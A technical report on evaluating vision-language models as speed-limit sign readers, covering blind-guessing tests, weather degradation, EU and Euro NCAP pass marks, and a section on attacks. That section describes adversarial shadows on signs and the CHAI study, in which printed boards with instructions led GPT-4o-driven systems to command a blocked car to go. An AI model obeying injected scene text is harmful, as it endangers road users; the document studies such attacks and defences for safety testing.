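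Mismatched units can distort a score just as badly. *DriveHierarchy* (2026) asked 15 open models to mark where an object was in an image. Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 67.3 out of 100, but the newer Qwen3-VL-32B scored 1.1, and 12 other models scored below 6. Some models give positions in pixels and others on a fixed scale from 0 to 1,000, which probably explains many of the low scores. This task accounts for about three quarters of Qwen2.5-VL-72B's lead over the second-placed model in the overall ranking.

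### How guessing can score well

Xie and colleagues also found that "going straight" was the right answer to 78.6% of an earlier driving benchmark's questions about what the car would do next. A model that always gave this answer would beat many models that inferred the answer from the image. The researchers balanced the answers in their own benchmark.

Speed limits are just as unevenly distributed. Suppose a developer collects 1,000 images of speed-limit signs in towns, of which 780 show a limit of 50, 150 a limit of 30, 50 a limit of 70 and 20 a limit of 20. One model always answers 50. Another correctly reads three quarters of the signs at each limit and answers "unreadable" for the rest.

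| | Always answers 50 | Reads 75%, declines the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 78% | 75% |
| Average of the scores for each limit | 25% | 75% |
| Limits reported too high | 170 | 0 |
| Correct answers with the images removed | 78% | 0% |

The model that never reads a sign has the higher overall accuracy, although it would let a car drive at 50 past every 30 and 20 sign in the test. Averaging the scores for each speed limit corrects the ranking. As the last row suggests, the developer can test more directly whether a model uses the images by removing them and checking how much its score falls.

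### Removing the image

To test whether a model uses the image, Xie and colleagues replaced the images with black ones. One set of 200 multiple-choice questions asked whether a vehicle or pedestrian was going ahead, turning left or turning right. Random guessing would score about 33%, and people who saw the images scored 93.3%.

| Model | With the image | With a black image |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0% | 59.5% |
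| Phi-3.5 | 56.5% | 58.5% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 59.0% | 56.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.0% | 34.5% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 60.0% | 23.5% |
| Phi-3 | 54.5% | 17.5% |

GPT-4o got one more question right without the images than with them. It may have got different questions right each time, so this doesn't prove that it ignored the images, but they didn't make it more accurate. The questions gave clues by naming the camera and the object's position in the picture. The two lowest scores are well below chance, perhaps because those models declined to answer some questions. If so, a large drop in score without the images is partly a good sign.

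Qwen2-VL-72B and GPT-4o were almost equally accurate with the images, so those scores alone could not have shown that the images made such a difference to one model and none to the other. The comparison isn't entirely even, though, because in selecting the test questions the researchers favored ones that GPT-4o could answer.

Open questions were even easier to answer without the images. Advice to slow down and keep a safe distance suits almost any street, and GPT-4o's average grade for suggesting what the car should do fell only from 75.8 to 73.2 when the images were removed.

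A later benchmark shows a clearer benefit from the images. *GeoDrive-Bench* (Ma, Xiao and Jiang, 2026) tested open models on driving questions from six countries. Without the images, accuracy fell from 60.1% to 45.5% for Gemma3-12B, from 61.0% to 48.5% for InternVL3-8B, and from 58.8% to 47.2% for Qwen3-VL-8B. All three still kept at least three quarters of their original accuracy.

A tester who tells a model that the image is missing may underestimate how well it can score without one. In *MIRAGE*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial models, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, on six general and medical benchmarks. When the researchers removed the images without telling the models, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average. When they told GPT-5.1 that there was no image and asked it to guess, its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks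 they tried.

The models in that study also described images they had never received, sometimes with invented details such as number plates. A sign reader that does this could report a speed limit after the camera feed has failed. Testers should therefore count any speed limit the model gives for a missing image as a hallucination, even if it is the right limit for the road.

Asadi and colleagues suggest deleting every question that any of the tested models gets right without the image. This left them with only about a quarter of the questions and changed the ranking of the models on two of three benchmarks. The rule would not work well for speed limits, because if one model always answered 50, every 50 sign would be deleted from the test, including the hard ones. Balancing the limits in the test and reporting a score for each is better.

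### Changing the image and the question

Removing the whole image can still miss some guesses. A model may recognise a town from the houses and answer 50 without using the sign. Its accuracy will fall when the image disappears, because the houses disappear too, and it will seem to have been reading signs. To catch this, the tester has to change only the sign:

| Image of a town street | A model that reads the sign | A model that guesses from the street |
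|---|---|---|
| Original, with a 50 sign | 50 | 50 |
| Same image with the sign painted out | No sign | 50 |
| Same image with the digits changed to 30 | 30 | 50 |

Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar (2026), in *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?*, applied a similar idea to weather. They asked six open models yes-or-no questions from the driver's point of view, such as whether to turn on the headlights. They then added artificial fog, rain and snow to 24 clear scenes and recorded how often each model changed its answer. They also reworded the questions and negated some, for example by asking whether headlights were *not* needed.

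| Model | Correct overall | Correct when the answer is yes | Correct when the answer is no | Answer changed with the weather | Correct on negative questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OV 8B | 78.3% | 74.5% | 81.5% | 32.6% | 44.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 76.2% | 72.8% | 79.0% | 34.2% | 73.4% |
| InternVL3 8B | 75.8% | 85.8% | 67.4% | 27.9% | 52.2% |
| PaliGemma 3B | 66.7% | 67.8% | 65.8% | 39.3% | 48.6% |
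| SmolVLM 2.2B | 66.7% | 43.8% | 85.8% | 28.1% | 43.2% |
| Moondream 2B | 60.1% | 76.0% | 46.5% | 13.4% | 36.6% |

PaliGemma and SmolVLM had the same overall accuracy, but SmolVLM reached it by answering no most of the time. Moondream tended to answer yes. Shown a speed-limit sign, a model like Moondream might answer yes to both "Is the limit 30?" and "Is the limit 80?", so a test should ask for the number instead.

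The column on changed answers is harder to interpret. Fog should change a model's answer about headlights but not about whether there is a junction ahead, so changing 100% of its answers would be a bad result. PaliGemma changed its answers most often and was still wrong on a third of the questions. With edited speed-limit signs, the tester knows the right answer for both versions of the sign and can count how often the model gets both right.

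Rewording the weather questions without changing their meaning left 78.5% to 87.1% of the answers the same, depending on the model. For a second set, about junctions, only 55.3% to 61.1% stayed the same. Consistency alone is not enough, because a model that always answers yes is perfectly consistent. The negative questions expose such a model, and five of the six models did no better than about chance on them.

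Some of the junction questions were about whether objects were to the left, to the right or straight ahead, the kind of judgement a model needs to match a sign to a lane. Accuracy on these ranged from 48.2% to 75.4%. Qwen2.5-VL had the highest accuracy on the whole junction set, at 78.8%, but it was right on 88.0% of the questions whose answer was no and only 51.3% of those whose answer was yes. These figures imply that the correct answer was no for about three quarters of the questions, so a program that always answered no would have scored about 75%, higher than the other five models.

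Gangisetty and colleagues also ran the questions with a blank image and found that models often gave confident driving advice anyway. A weakness of the study is that a program derived the right answers from existing labels, some of them from nuScenes. Other researchers had reported errors in the nuScenes labels, which is why Mahawatta Dona and colleagues relabelled their nuScenes images by hand.

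Pairs of nearly identical images can serve the same purpose as edited ones. *Drive-P2D* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used 60 such pairs and counted how often a model chose the right driving action for both images. If a model is right 60% of the time and its errors are independent, it should get both images right in 36% of pairs. Almost every model did worse than this calculation predicted. For speed limits, a pair could show a 30 sign and an 80 sign on similar roads. A model that always answers 30 would then get half the images right but never both in a pair.

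For models that use video, the tester can also shuffle the frames. Winter and colleagues trained VLMs to predict a car's future speed and found that most of the improvement remained when the frames were in the wrong order. The models had therefore learned little about how the scene changed over time.

### Results for current models

The most detailed grounding tests on driving images cover open models, most of them small. Ma and colleagues left out closed commercial models because they wanted models whose training they could study and change. Other driving studies include commercial models, but older ones. In Drive-P2D, GPT-4.1 scored 64.8% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 57.4%. *How Well Do Vision-Language Models Understand Sequential Driving Scenes?* (2026) tested more than 25 models and found little difference between model families. Qwen averaged 52.8%, Gemini 51.2%, Claude 50.5% and GPT 49.4%. Safety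 filters made some commercial models unusable for the test, which would also rule them out for a car.

More recent commercial models have been tested on general vision. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) gave 4,751 questions to five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with and without the image. For 46% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly without the image. The study counted answers, refusals and empty responses separately, which showed that only 805 questions had usable GPT-5.5 answers under both conditions. The study warns that its estimate of how much the image helped GPT-5.5 therefore rests on a small and unrepresentative set.

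*An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tested models on tasks that require looking around an image several times. GPT-5.5 solved 10.6% of them at its highest reasoning setting and Claude Fable 5 solved 3.5%, while people solved 96.1%. With reasoning turned off, GPT-5.5 solved 2.4% with or without the image. A carmaker that turns reasoning off to save time therefore can't rely on results from the highest setting.

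None of these studies tested whether a current commercial model reads speed limits correctly from a car, or what it answers when someone covers the sign.

### What a sign-reading test should contain

The model should return the number, the unit, whether the limit applies to this car, and a status: "read", "no sign" or "unreadable". The three statuses keep a clear road apart from a dirty sign. The tester can then sort every answer into one of these groups:

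| The image shows | The model returns | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A legible 30 sign | 30 km/h | Correct |
| A legible 30 sign | 80 km/h | Misreading, too high |
| A legible 30 sign | 30 mph | Wrong unit |
| A legible 30 sign | No sign | Omission |
| A legible 30 sign | Unreadable | Unnecessary refusal |
| A sign that people can't read either | Unreadable | Correct refusal |
| No sign | 50 km/h | Hallucination |
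| Anything | Nothing, or text in the wrong format | No usable answer |

Tests need to count misreadings that are too high separately from those that are too low. *One Perception, All Maneuvers* (2026) makes a similar split for traffic lights, with one rate for wrongly reporting that the car may go and another for wrongly reporting that it must stop. Nemotron 3 Nano Omni had a false "stop" rate of 49% and never got a complete answer right, but it would look very safe if judged only by its false "go" rate, which was the lowest.

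Testers need to score separately whether the model can tell if a speed limit applies to the car. They have to give the model the same information it would have in the car, such as the vehicle type, the time and the planned route. The test set should include limits for exit lanes, limits that a plate restricts to lorries, limits that apply only at certain hours, and signs that end a limit.

People should establish the right answers, and they shouldn't have to rely on the same distant image. If the camera recorded the car passing the sign, they can read the number in a close frame and use it to label the earlier ones. They can judge separately whether a person could have read the sign in each earlier frame. Two people should label each image independently, with a third to settle disagreements, as Tang and colleagues did.

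Using another VLM to supply the answers is cheaper but risky. Ma and colleagues had a large Qwen model write their questions and answers and checked them with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which agreed with human experts in 91% of a sample. The check marked 11.0% of reviewed items as incorrect and 4.3% as ambiguous. The most common cause was a misjudged traffic light, followed by a misidentified road sign. Errors that both models share are worse, because the check can't find them. If both read a certain style of 30 speed-limit sign as 80, a tested model that makes the same mistake is marked correct.

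The test needs enough signs of every limit in the ODD, including rare ones, and signs from every country where the car will drive. In GeoDrive-Bench, Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 97.0% of the perception questions correctly for the United States but only 16.4% for Japan. Adding the relevant traffic rule to the prompt raised the Japanese score to 82.4%, so the model had probably recognised many of the signs without connecting them to the local rule.

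A balanced set has far more rare signs than a real road does. To estimate the error rate on the road, the tester can weight the results:

road error rate = Σ w(v) × e(v),

where w(v) is the share of signs on the road that show limit v, and e(v) is the share of those signs that the model gets wrong in the test. If 95% of signs show 50 and the model gets 1% of them wrong, and the other 5% show 20 and it gets 20% of those wrong, the road error rate is about 2%. The test report should still give the error rate for each limit. How many signs of each kind are enough is a statistical question.

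Tests have to use the same settings as the car. One of these is temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each token. At temperature 0 the software always picks the most probable token, so repeated runs should give almost the same answers. Asadi and colleagues had to use a temperature of 1 for OpenAI's reasoning models because the API didn't allow 0. Suppose a model at that setting answers 80 for a particular 30 sign 3% of the time. A single run would miss the error 97% of the time, and even 20 runs would miss it 54% of the time. Repeated runs show how stable the answers are, but tests also need images of other signs.

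The tester should also record the exact version of the model, since the same name can later refer to different software. Mahawatta Dona and colleagues did this for LLaVA by recording the identifier of the file behind the label "latest". Repeating the test with a few rewordings of the prompt will show how much the answers depend on its wording.

Finally, some of the test images should stay private. Developers train models on huge amounts of material from the internet, so a published test can end up in the training data. A model could then give the right limit for a sign because it was trained on that image and its answer.

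## Bad weather, degraded images and altered signs

A VLM that reads a 30 sign correctly on a clear day may fail at night, in fog or after someone has tampered with the sign. To measure this, testers take a set of images, change each one in a controlled way, keep the right answer the same and compare the outputs. If image x shows limit v, f is the model and Tₛ is the change at severity s, the error rate is

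e(s) = share of images for which f(Tₛ(x)) ≠ v,

and e(s) − e(0) is the damage done by the change. As in any test of a sign reader, testers should count refusals separately from wrong numbers.

Degrading an image leaves the right answer unchanged only until the sign becomes unreadable to people as well, so testers need people to look at the degraded images. Covering part of an image is especially tricky because it may hide the sign.

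In ISO 21448, a triggering condition is one that sets off a failure in a system working as designed. Engineers can estimate some of these before testing. If a car is travelling at 80 km/h and its camera needs a 10-millisecond exposure in poor light, the car moves 22 centimetres during the exposure. For a sign 15 metres ahead and 3 metres to the side, that movement causes about 5 pixels of blur in the full-size image from the earlier example. This is roughly the width of one stroke of the digit, enough to partly fill the open left side of a 3. Blur tests designed for whole street scenes often start at about this strength and go up to 25 pixels, so a test for sign reading needs finer steps.

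### When a stable score is a bad sign

The driving benchmark by Xie and colleagues includes 15 kinds of degraded image, including fog, rain, darkness, motion blur and camera failure. When the images were degraded, people's average score on questions about what other vehicles were doing fell from 47.7 to 38.3, while GPT-4o's barely changed, from 35.4 to 35.3.

The black-image tests showed that GPT-4o did about as well with no image, so fog could hardly lower its score. It was therefore no more robust than the human volunteers, and grounding tests have to come before fog tests.

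Xie and colleagues also tried mentioning the image degradation in the question, for example by asking about objects "in the snowy day". GPT-4o's accuracy then fell in 14 of the 15 conditions, by 9 points in fog and 13 in darkness. Some models began to answer that they couldn't tell from the image, which may be an improvement for a car. But the degradation has to be identified before a question can mention it, and when the researchers asked the models to name its type, their average accuracy was only 18% to 52%.

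### Artificial damage and real weather

Adding fog with software is cheap and gives the tester exact control. The results may not carry over to real fog, though.

*A Comparative Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models for 2D Object Detection* (Zhou, Ding and colleagues, 2026) compared ten large models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Claude 4.5, with two specialised detectors, YOLOv5 and the newer RT-DETRv4. Each model had to draw boxes around cars, people, traffic signs and other objects in PeSOTIF, a collection of 1,126 difficult road images. The main score runs from 0 to 1 and counts a box as correct if it overlaps the true one by at least half.

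Gemini 3 had the highest overall score, 0.695. It also beat both detectors on images with natural problems such as rain and snow. On images degraded by hand, YOLOv5 scored highest and RT-DETRv4 missed the fewest objects. A developer who tested only on hand-degraded images could therefore have picked a different model from one who tested in real weather. The two sets of images contain different scenes, so the type of degradation may not explain the whole difference.

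Gemini 3's lead also depended on a ruler that the researchers drew along the edges of every image to help the models state positions. Without it, Gemini 3's score fell to 0.525 and RT-DETRv4 beat all the large models. A carmaker could draw the same ruler, but the higher score applies only to the model used with the ruler. Zhou and colleagues suggest using large models as safety validators because they are generally too slow to do the detection themselves. The test didn't require any model to read the number on a sign.

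*Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports real-weather results for a system that finds signs with cameras and lidar. The system missed 0.72% of signs in fog and 0.52% in clear weather, but only 0.34% in moderate rain and 0.27% in heavy snow. Snow is unlikely to make signs easier to find, so the drives in snow probably differed in other ways, such as speed or type of road.

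At night, signs reflect headlights and stand out against the dark, and slower driving gives the camera more frames of each one. Software that darkens a daytime photograph dims the sign along with everything else, so it doesn't reproduce the way signs stand out at night. The people checking the results also had trouble finding distant signs in the dark, so the true miss rate at night may be higher than the measured one.

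Small signs are a problem in any weather. Zhao and colleagues tested models on sign crops smaller than 30 by 30 pixels, which would include a typical sign 60 metres away in the earlier example. CLIP, which matches pictures to phrases, got 93.1% right, and ResNet50, a conventional network, got 87.7%. Every model did worse on these crops than on the full test set. Even CLIP's error rate of about 7% is high, because the car should already be braking at that distance.

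*Beyond Scene Priors* (2026) gives an example in which the model answered "No restriction" for a night-time image where glare and motion blur had smeared a round overhead sign. This could be worse than not reporting the sign, because a system that acts on the answer might cancel the limit it is already following.

### Measuring the output that matters

Some developers measure robustness inside the model. They compare the embedding of the clean image with that of the degraded one, and treat a small difference as a sign of stability. Richards (2026), in *Task-Aligned Stability Analysis of Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving Hazard Detection*, tested whether this works, using CLIP and 2,000 road images. CLIP generates no text, so Richards built a hazard score from how well an image matched certain phrases:

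hazard score = best match with a hazardous phrase − best match with a harmless phrase.

The hazardous phrases included "a pedestrian crossing the road", and the harmless ones included "a clear road with no obstacles". A positive score counts as a hazard. Richards degraded each image in seven ways at five strengths, and recorded how far the embedding moved, how far the hazard score moved and whether the verdict flipped. A correlation of 1 between the two movements would mean that images whose embeddings moved further always had hazard scores that moved further too.

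| Change to the image | Correlation | Verdicts flipped | Hazard lost | Hazard added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion blur | 0.46 | 24.2% | 20.1% | 4.2% |
| Part of the image covered | 0.27 | 17.8% | 2.5% | 15.3% |
| Ordinary blur | 0.59 | 16.2% | 13.5% | 2.7% |
| Low light | 0.55 | 15.4% | 12.0% | 3.4% |
| Fog | 0.35 | 10.8% | 5.1% | 5.8% |
| Heavy compression | 0.71 | 10.8% | 10.2% | 0.7% |
| Lower resolution | 0.62 | 5.9% | 4.1% | 1.8% |

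Because all the vectors involved have length 1, the hazard score can move at most twice as far as the embedding. In practice it moved at most about 0.05 to 0.07 times as far. But the verdict flips whenever the score crosses zero, so even a tiny change can flip it if the score starts close to zero. Nearly a quarter of the verdicts flipped under motion blur, so many scores must have started close to zero.

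Speed-limit signs would probably show the problem more clearly. Closing the left side of a 3 changes only a few pixels and should barely move the embedding of a whole street scene, yet the model's answer may change from 30 to 80. Light fog changes every pixel but may leave a nearby sign easy to read. A developer who watched only the embedding would worry about the fog rather than the altered digit, so the test has to measure the speed limit the model outputs.

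Most kinds of damage flipped verdicts from hazard to no hazard, while covering part of the image mostly caused false alarms. However, Richards compared each verdict with the one for the clean image and had no independent labels, so some flips may have corrected a mistake.

A second 2026 study looked at a different stand-in for the final output. Cheng and Li (2026), in *Semantic Misalignment in Vision-Language Models under Perceptual Degradation*, compared VLM answers with segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel of an image as road, person, sign and so on. They applied blur, darkness and a black rectangle to street scenes, each at three strengths. The abstract describes moderate losses in segmentation that lead to severe failures in VLMs, but the results are less clear than that. These are the figures for a segmentation network, DeepLabV3+, and for Qwen2-VL, the study's main text-generating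 model:

| Image | Segmentation score | Objects named by Qwen2-VL that weren't there | Images where it left out something critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 77% | 12% | 72% |
| Strongest darkness | 26% | 15% | 70% |
| Strongest blur | 43% | 17% | 86% |
| Largest black rectangle | 41% | 9% | 78% |

A fall from 77% to 26% is more than moderate. Qwen2-VL already left out something critical in 72% of the clean images, and degradation added at most 14 points. All the omission rates are multiples of 2%, which suggests about 50 images per condition, so those 14 points may represent only seven images. The black rectangle could also hide a pedestrian completely, and the scoring would still count the pedestrian as left out.

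The VLMs received the degraded images directly and never the segmentation, so poor segmentation did not cause their errors. The study compares two systems that had the same bad input. In the dark, the segmentation score fell by two thirds while Qwen2-VL's omissions hardly changed. This suggests that the segmentation score is a poor guide to the VLM's omissions, which agrees with Richards.

The safety judgements are harder still to interpret. Cheng and Li asked the models whether it was safe to proceed, and counted Qwen2-VL as wrong on every clean image. Only 4% of its answers contained a usable yes or no, and they counted the rest as errors, so its error rate mostly measures formatting. CLIP's error rate fell from 58% on clean images to 24% under medium blur. Blur is unlikely to have improved its judgement and may have pushed it towards whichever answer was more often correct in the test.

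In one example, a GPT model answered "uncertain" when a large rectangle blocked the middle of the image. Cheng and Li treat this as a failure because a car needs a decision. But "uncertain" seems more like the right answer when the camera is blocked, as long as the car has a safe fallback.

### Altering a sign and adding an instruction

Weather doesn't choose the worst possible place for a smudge, but a person can. Someone who wants to mislead a car can alter what a sign appears to show, or add text that the model treats as an instruction. These call for different tests:

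| What someone does | What the model should do | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Alters a 30 sign so that software takes it for an 80 | Answer 30 or "unreadable" | It gets the number wrong |
| Puts up a board telling vehicles to drive on | Carry on following the real signs and the traffic | It reads the board correctly and obeys it |
| Puts up a convincing but unauthorised 80 sign | Rely on other information about the road | It reads the number correctly, but 80 is not the applicable speed limit |

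Better reading helps only with the altered sign. Reading the board or the unauthorised sign perfectly still doesn't establish whether the car should follow it. A driving system also can't ignore all text in the scene, because it has to obey the text on speed-limit signs.

### Altered signs

*Toward Inherently Robust VLMs Against Visual Perception Attacks* (MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues, 2025), a study led from Clemson University, found that VLMs can be harder to fool with altered signs than conventional networks. The researchers trained six open VLMs on German traffic signs. Before this training, the models named at most 31% of the signs correctly. The researchers then tested them on signs with shadows designed to cause errors, a kind of image that was not in the training data.

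| Model | Normal signs | Signs with shadows |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 (conventional) | 94.9% | 55.8% |
| ViT-small (conventional) | 96.2% | 23.1% |
| MobileVLM | 88.2% | 79.6% |
| LLaVA-7B | 95.9% | 80.1% |
| Qwen-VL | 95.8% | 82.8% |
| NVILA-8B | 99.0% | 86.0% |
| LLaVA-13B | 97.2% | 86.5% |

The conventional networks lost 39 and 73 points, while the VLMs, including a sixth model, MoE-LLaVA, lost between 9 and 16. The average loss in the abstract is smaller, at under 8%, but it covers lane keeping and vehicle detection as well as signs. The paper also has inconsistent scores on altered signs for its best model, NVILA-8B, with about 98% in the introduction and 86% in the results.

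Even on the less favorable figures, the VLMs have a large advantage, but they still get 13% to 20% of the altered signs wrong. The shadows also came from a method that other researchers had developed to fool conventional networks. Shadows designed to fool a particular VLM might succeed more often.

### Text that the model obeys

In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested the other kind of attack by placing signs with misleading instructions in the camera's view. They counted an attack as successful when the model chose the action the attacker wanted. One target was DriveLM, a research system that asks a VLM a series of questions about six camera images and then has it choose an action. They ran DriveLM with two general-purpose models, GPT-4o and InternVL2.5-8B.

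The attack on GPT-4o succeeded 81.8% of the time on the images used to prepare it and 81.9% on new ones. Without a sign, GPT-4o chose the attacker's action for only 2.1% of the new images. InternVL chose it 51.3% of the time with the sign and 33.1% without, so the sign raised the rate by only about 18 percentage points.

The researchers then printed the signs and tested them with a small robotic car. Another vehicle blocked the car's way, so the right command was to stop. A sign succeeded if the model told the car to go.

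| | No sign | Sign on the vehicle ahead | Sign beside the route |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.3% | 87.8% | 92.5% |
| InternVL | 17.4% | 54.3% | 42.1% |

In one case, GPT-4o's explanation mentioned a possible collision but then gave the sign as a reason to move forward. The model had detected the obstacle, so a perception test would have found nothing wrong.

These results show the commands the VLM gives when nothing else checks them. A separate checking layer like Waymo's might still stop the car from driving into an obstacle. GPT-4o is also an old model by now, but *Devil in the Lens* (2026), a study of similar attacks on wearable cameras, found that stronger reasoning does not necessarily make a model more resistant.

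### Why both results can hold

The Clemson and CHAI experiments differ in almost every respect:

| | MohajerAnsari and colleagues | Burbano and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the attack changes | How a sign looks | What the text in the scene tells the model to do |
| What the model has to produce | The name of the sign | A driving action |
| Models | VLMs trained on traffic signs | General-purpose VLMs |
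| Attack designed against | Conventional networks | The model under test |

The most important distinction is probably between how text looks and what it means. *QuISE* (Lu, Yin and Huang, 2026) tested two VLMs on 600 images with added misleading text, none of them chosen for driving. The models answered 57.1% of the questions correctly on average, against 88.9% without the added text. Changing how the text looked, for example by blurring or rotating it, raised the score only to 64.6%, while changing or removing its meaning raised it to 86.6%.

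A VLM's broad training may help it recognise a 30 sign under a strange shadow, but it also lets the model read and follow a misleading board. Burbano and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's greater vulnerability to its better text recognition. If they are right, a carmaker that switches to a model with better text recognition could make its cars more resistant to altered signs but more vulnerable to added instructions. Neither study included the other's attack, so it is not yet known how the Clemson models would respond to a misleading board.

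### What the defences achieve

The usual defence against altered signs is to include altered examples in the training data. In the Clemson experiments, this raised YOLOv5's accuracy on altered signs from 56% to 69%, but lowered it on normal signs from about 95% to 74%. If one sign in a thousand were altered, the retrained network would make about five times as many errors overall as the original. The accuracy of the two VLMs retrained this way changed by no more than 3 percentage points.

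Cleaning up the image before the network processes it can raise or lower accuracy. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and Pesé, 2026) tested nine common defences, and each made results worse for at least one combination of network, attack and dataset. Compressing the image, for instance, improved one network's accuracy by 8.7 points against printed patches but cut it by 11.8 points against shadows. A defence tested against only one kind of attack may therefore do harm overall.

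Their own method uses a VLM only during training. The VLM writes a description of each type of sign, and a small conventional network learns to match images of signs to those descriptions as well as to the usual labels. Only the small network runs in the car. This method improved accuracy against every attack they tried, by up to 12.5 percentage points against shadows and 13.2 against added light. However, the network with the largest gain against shadows still misclassified 26% of shadowed signs, and they didn't adapt the attacks to the new training.

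For bad weather, Xie and colleagues had a VLM identify the type of degradation and pick a program to restore the image. This recovered roughly a quarter of the accuracy that two object detectors had lost. The method would need careful testing on signs, because a program that sharpens a smeared digit can produce the wrong digit.

Defences against added text are harder to use in a car. The simplest is to have the model look for suspicious text before it answers. In tests by Lu and colleagues, this corrected 19% to 29% of the errors caused by the added text, but made 2% to 13% of the right answers wrong. Their own defence finds text that might affect the answer and makes two copies of the image, replacing that text with different irrelevant words in each. If the model gives the same answer for both copies, that answer replaces the original. This corrected 68% to 75% of the errors and made about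 1% of the right answers wrong.

A sign reader needs the text that this method removes. On ordinary questions about text in images, one model kept only about 80% of its normal performance, and performance could drop further on speed limits. If the method replaces the "30" on a sign with one irrelevant word and then another, the model may answer "no sign" both times. Because the two answers agree, the defence would discard a correct 30. The same would happen if the model guessed 50 both times from the look of the street.

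Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026) address this conflict in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* They point out that the words "turn right" may guide a car around a roadblock, refer to a car park or lead it off a cliff. The six existing defences they tested made the models ignore useful instructions along with harmful ones. Their alternative separates perceiving the scene from deciding what to do, and judges whether each instruction is reliable. They report that it kept more than 95% of the helpful instructions and cut the success rate of misleading ones to about 3%. Much of their testing involved image editing and household tasks, so a carmaker would have to repeat it with road signs, including temporary ones and boards held up by road workers.

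A carmaker can also limit what a successful attack can do. If the VLM may pass only a number, a unit and a status to the rest of the car, a board with an instruction to drive on can at worst corrupt the speed limit, which the car can check against other sources as it drives. A VLA has no such restriction between reading and acting. To test one, engineers have to run the same scene with and without the added text and compare the planned paths.

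## How many correct readings are enough

Tests of a sign reader produce error counts, such as two misread speed limits in 1,000 images. A carmaker then has to decide whether two errors are few enough, and whether 1,000 images were enough to tell. EU law sets a pass mark for the speed-limit display in new cars, but it allows far more errors than would be safe in a driverless car. Showing that a model's error rate is much lower than that requires testing it on tens of thousands of signs.

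### The EU's pass mark

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) sets the rules for intelligent speed assistance (ISA). They apply to the complete system of camera, map and software, so a VLM would have to meet them only as part of a car. In a road test, the car must identify the correct speed limit for at least 90% of the total distance and at least 80% of the distance on each of three road types: urban roads, non-urban roads, and motorways and similar roads. The manufacturer must maintain this reliability for at least 14 years after building the car.

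The car also has to determine the limit within two seconds of passing a sign. At 80 km/h it covers 44 metres in that time, so it can meet the rule and still display 80 for the first 44 metres of a village.

The test covers only good conditions. The sign must be undamaged, uncovered and of standard design, and the car must have a clear view of it for at least one second. Misreading a muddy 30 sign as 80 therefore does not count against the car. Fog, heavy rain, snow and blinding sun are also excluded.

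A technical service, a testing organisation that the approval authority appoints, checks the system in three steps. It starts by choosing and placing at least three different signs that show a number, both printed and electronic. Their positions must not be in the car's map, so the test shows whether the car can detect a temporary sign at road works. The car has to display the right limit for every sign, but a system that misread half of all signs would still pass a three-sign test one time in eight. For the other signs in the EU's catalogue, the manufacturer only has to submit documents showing that the system handles them.

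The next step uses at least three signs that set a limit without stating it, such as a town sign or a crossed-out number. The last step is a drive of 400 km on public roads. Each of the three road types makes up at least a quarter of the route, and at least 15% of the distance is in darkness. The testers can stop after 300 km if the score has stayed within 5% either way over the last 50 km. They may also accept the manufacturer's own data for parts of the test. The score is

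distance with the correct limit / total distance × 100%.

### What the distance score hides

Suppose a car produces these results over 100 km:

| Road type | Distance | Distance with the wrong limit | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urban | 30 km | 6 km | 80% |
| Non-urban | 30 km | 2 km | 93% |
| Motorway | 40 km | 2 km | 95% |
| Total | 100 km | 10 km | 90% |

The car passes, although it had the wrong limit for a fifth of the urban distance. Over the full 400 km, that would be 24 km of town streets.

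Like ordinary accuracy, the score treats all errors alike. The 6 km could be one long road where the car showed 50 instead of 70, or twelve streets of 500 metres where it showed 50 instead of 30.

Some wrong speed limits count as correct. Where a national limit depends on conditions such as the weather or the time of year, the system is allowed to assume the most common case. France, for example, lowers its general motorway limit from 130 to 110 km/h in rain, but a system that always shows 130 there can still get full marks.

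Chance also affects the result. If a route has 100 equally long stretches, each with its own speed limit, and errors on them are independent, a car that gets 85% of such stretches right in the long run has about a 10% chance of reaching the overall mark of 90%, while one that gets 92% right has about an 18% chance of missing it.

The rule provides little evidence about how well ISA works after approval. It required manufacturers to report how much people drive with ISA switched on and how often they override it, but not how often the displayed limit is wrong. Owners get free map updates for seven years, half as long as the system has to stay reliable, and the manufacturer may charge for updates after that.

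The regulation's requirement to have the right speed limit 90% of the time doesn't apply when a car drives itself. ISA may switch off without notifying the driver while an automated system controls the speed and detects objects and events on the road. The regulation gives automated lane keeping as an example. The exemption probably doesn't apply to Level 2 systems, because they leave part of that work to the driver.

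### Euro NCAP's road test

Euro NCAP publishes the voluntary star ratings that many European car buyers look up. From 2026 it tests speed-limit displays on public roads, where its earlier independent checks used test tracks, according to ETSC's *Euro NCAP* (2026). Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Vehicle Assistance Protocol* (2026) sets out the scoring, which differs from the EU's in several ways:

| | EU approval | Euro NCAP |
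|---|---|---|
| Consequence | The car needs it for approval | Up to 4 of 40 points for driver assistance |
| Length of the drive | 400 km, or 300 km if the score is steady | At least 2,000 km in three to five countries |
| Correct by distance | At least 90%, and 80% on each road type | More than 80% |
| Correct by event | No score | "> 80 -10%" |
| Urban share of the route | At least 25% | 5% to 10% |
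| Share at night | At least 15% | At least 10% |

A car can get a high Euro NCAP distance score even if it fails in towns. If 10% of a 2,000 km route is urban and the car shows the wrong speed limit on all of the urban part but the right one elsewhere, it still scores 90%, well above the pass mark.

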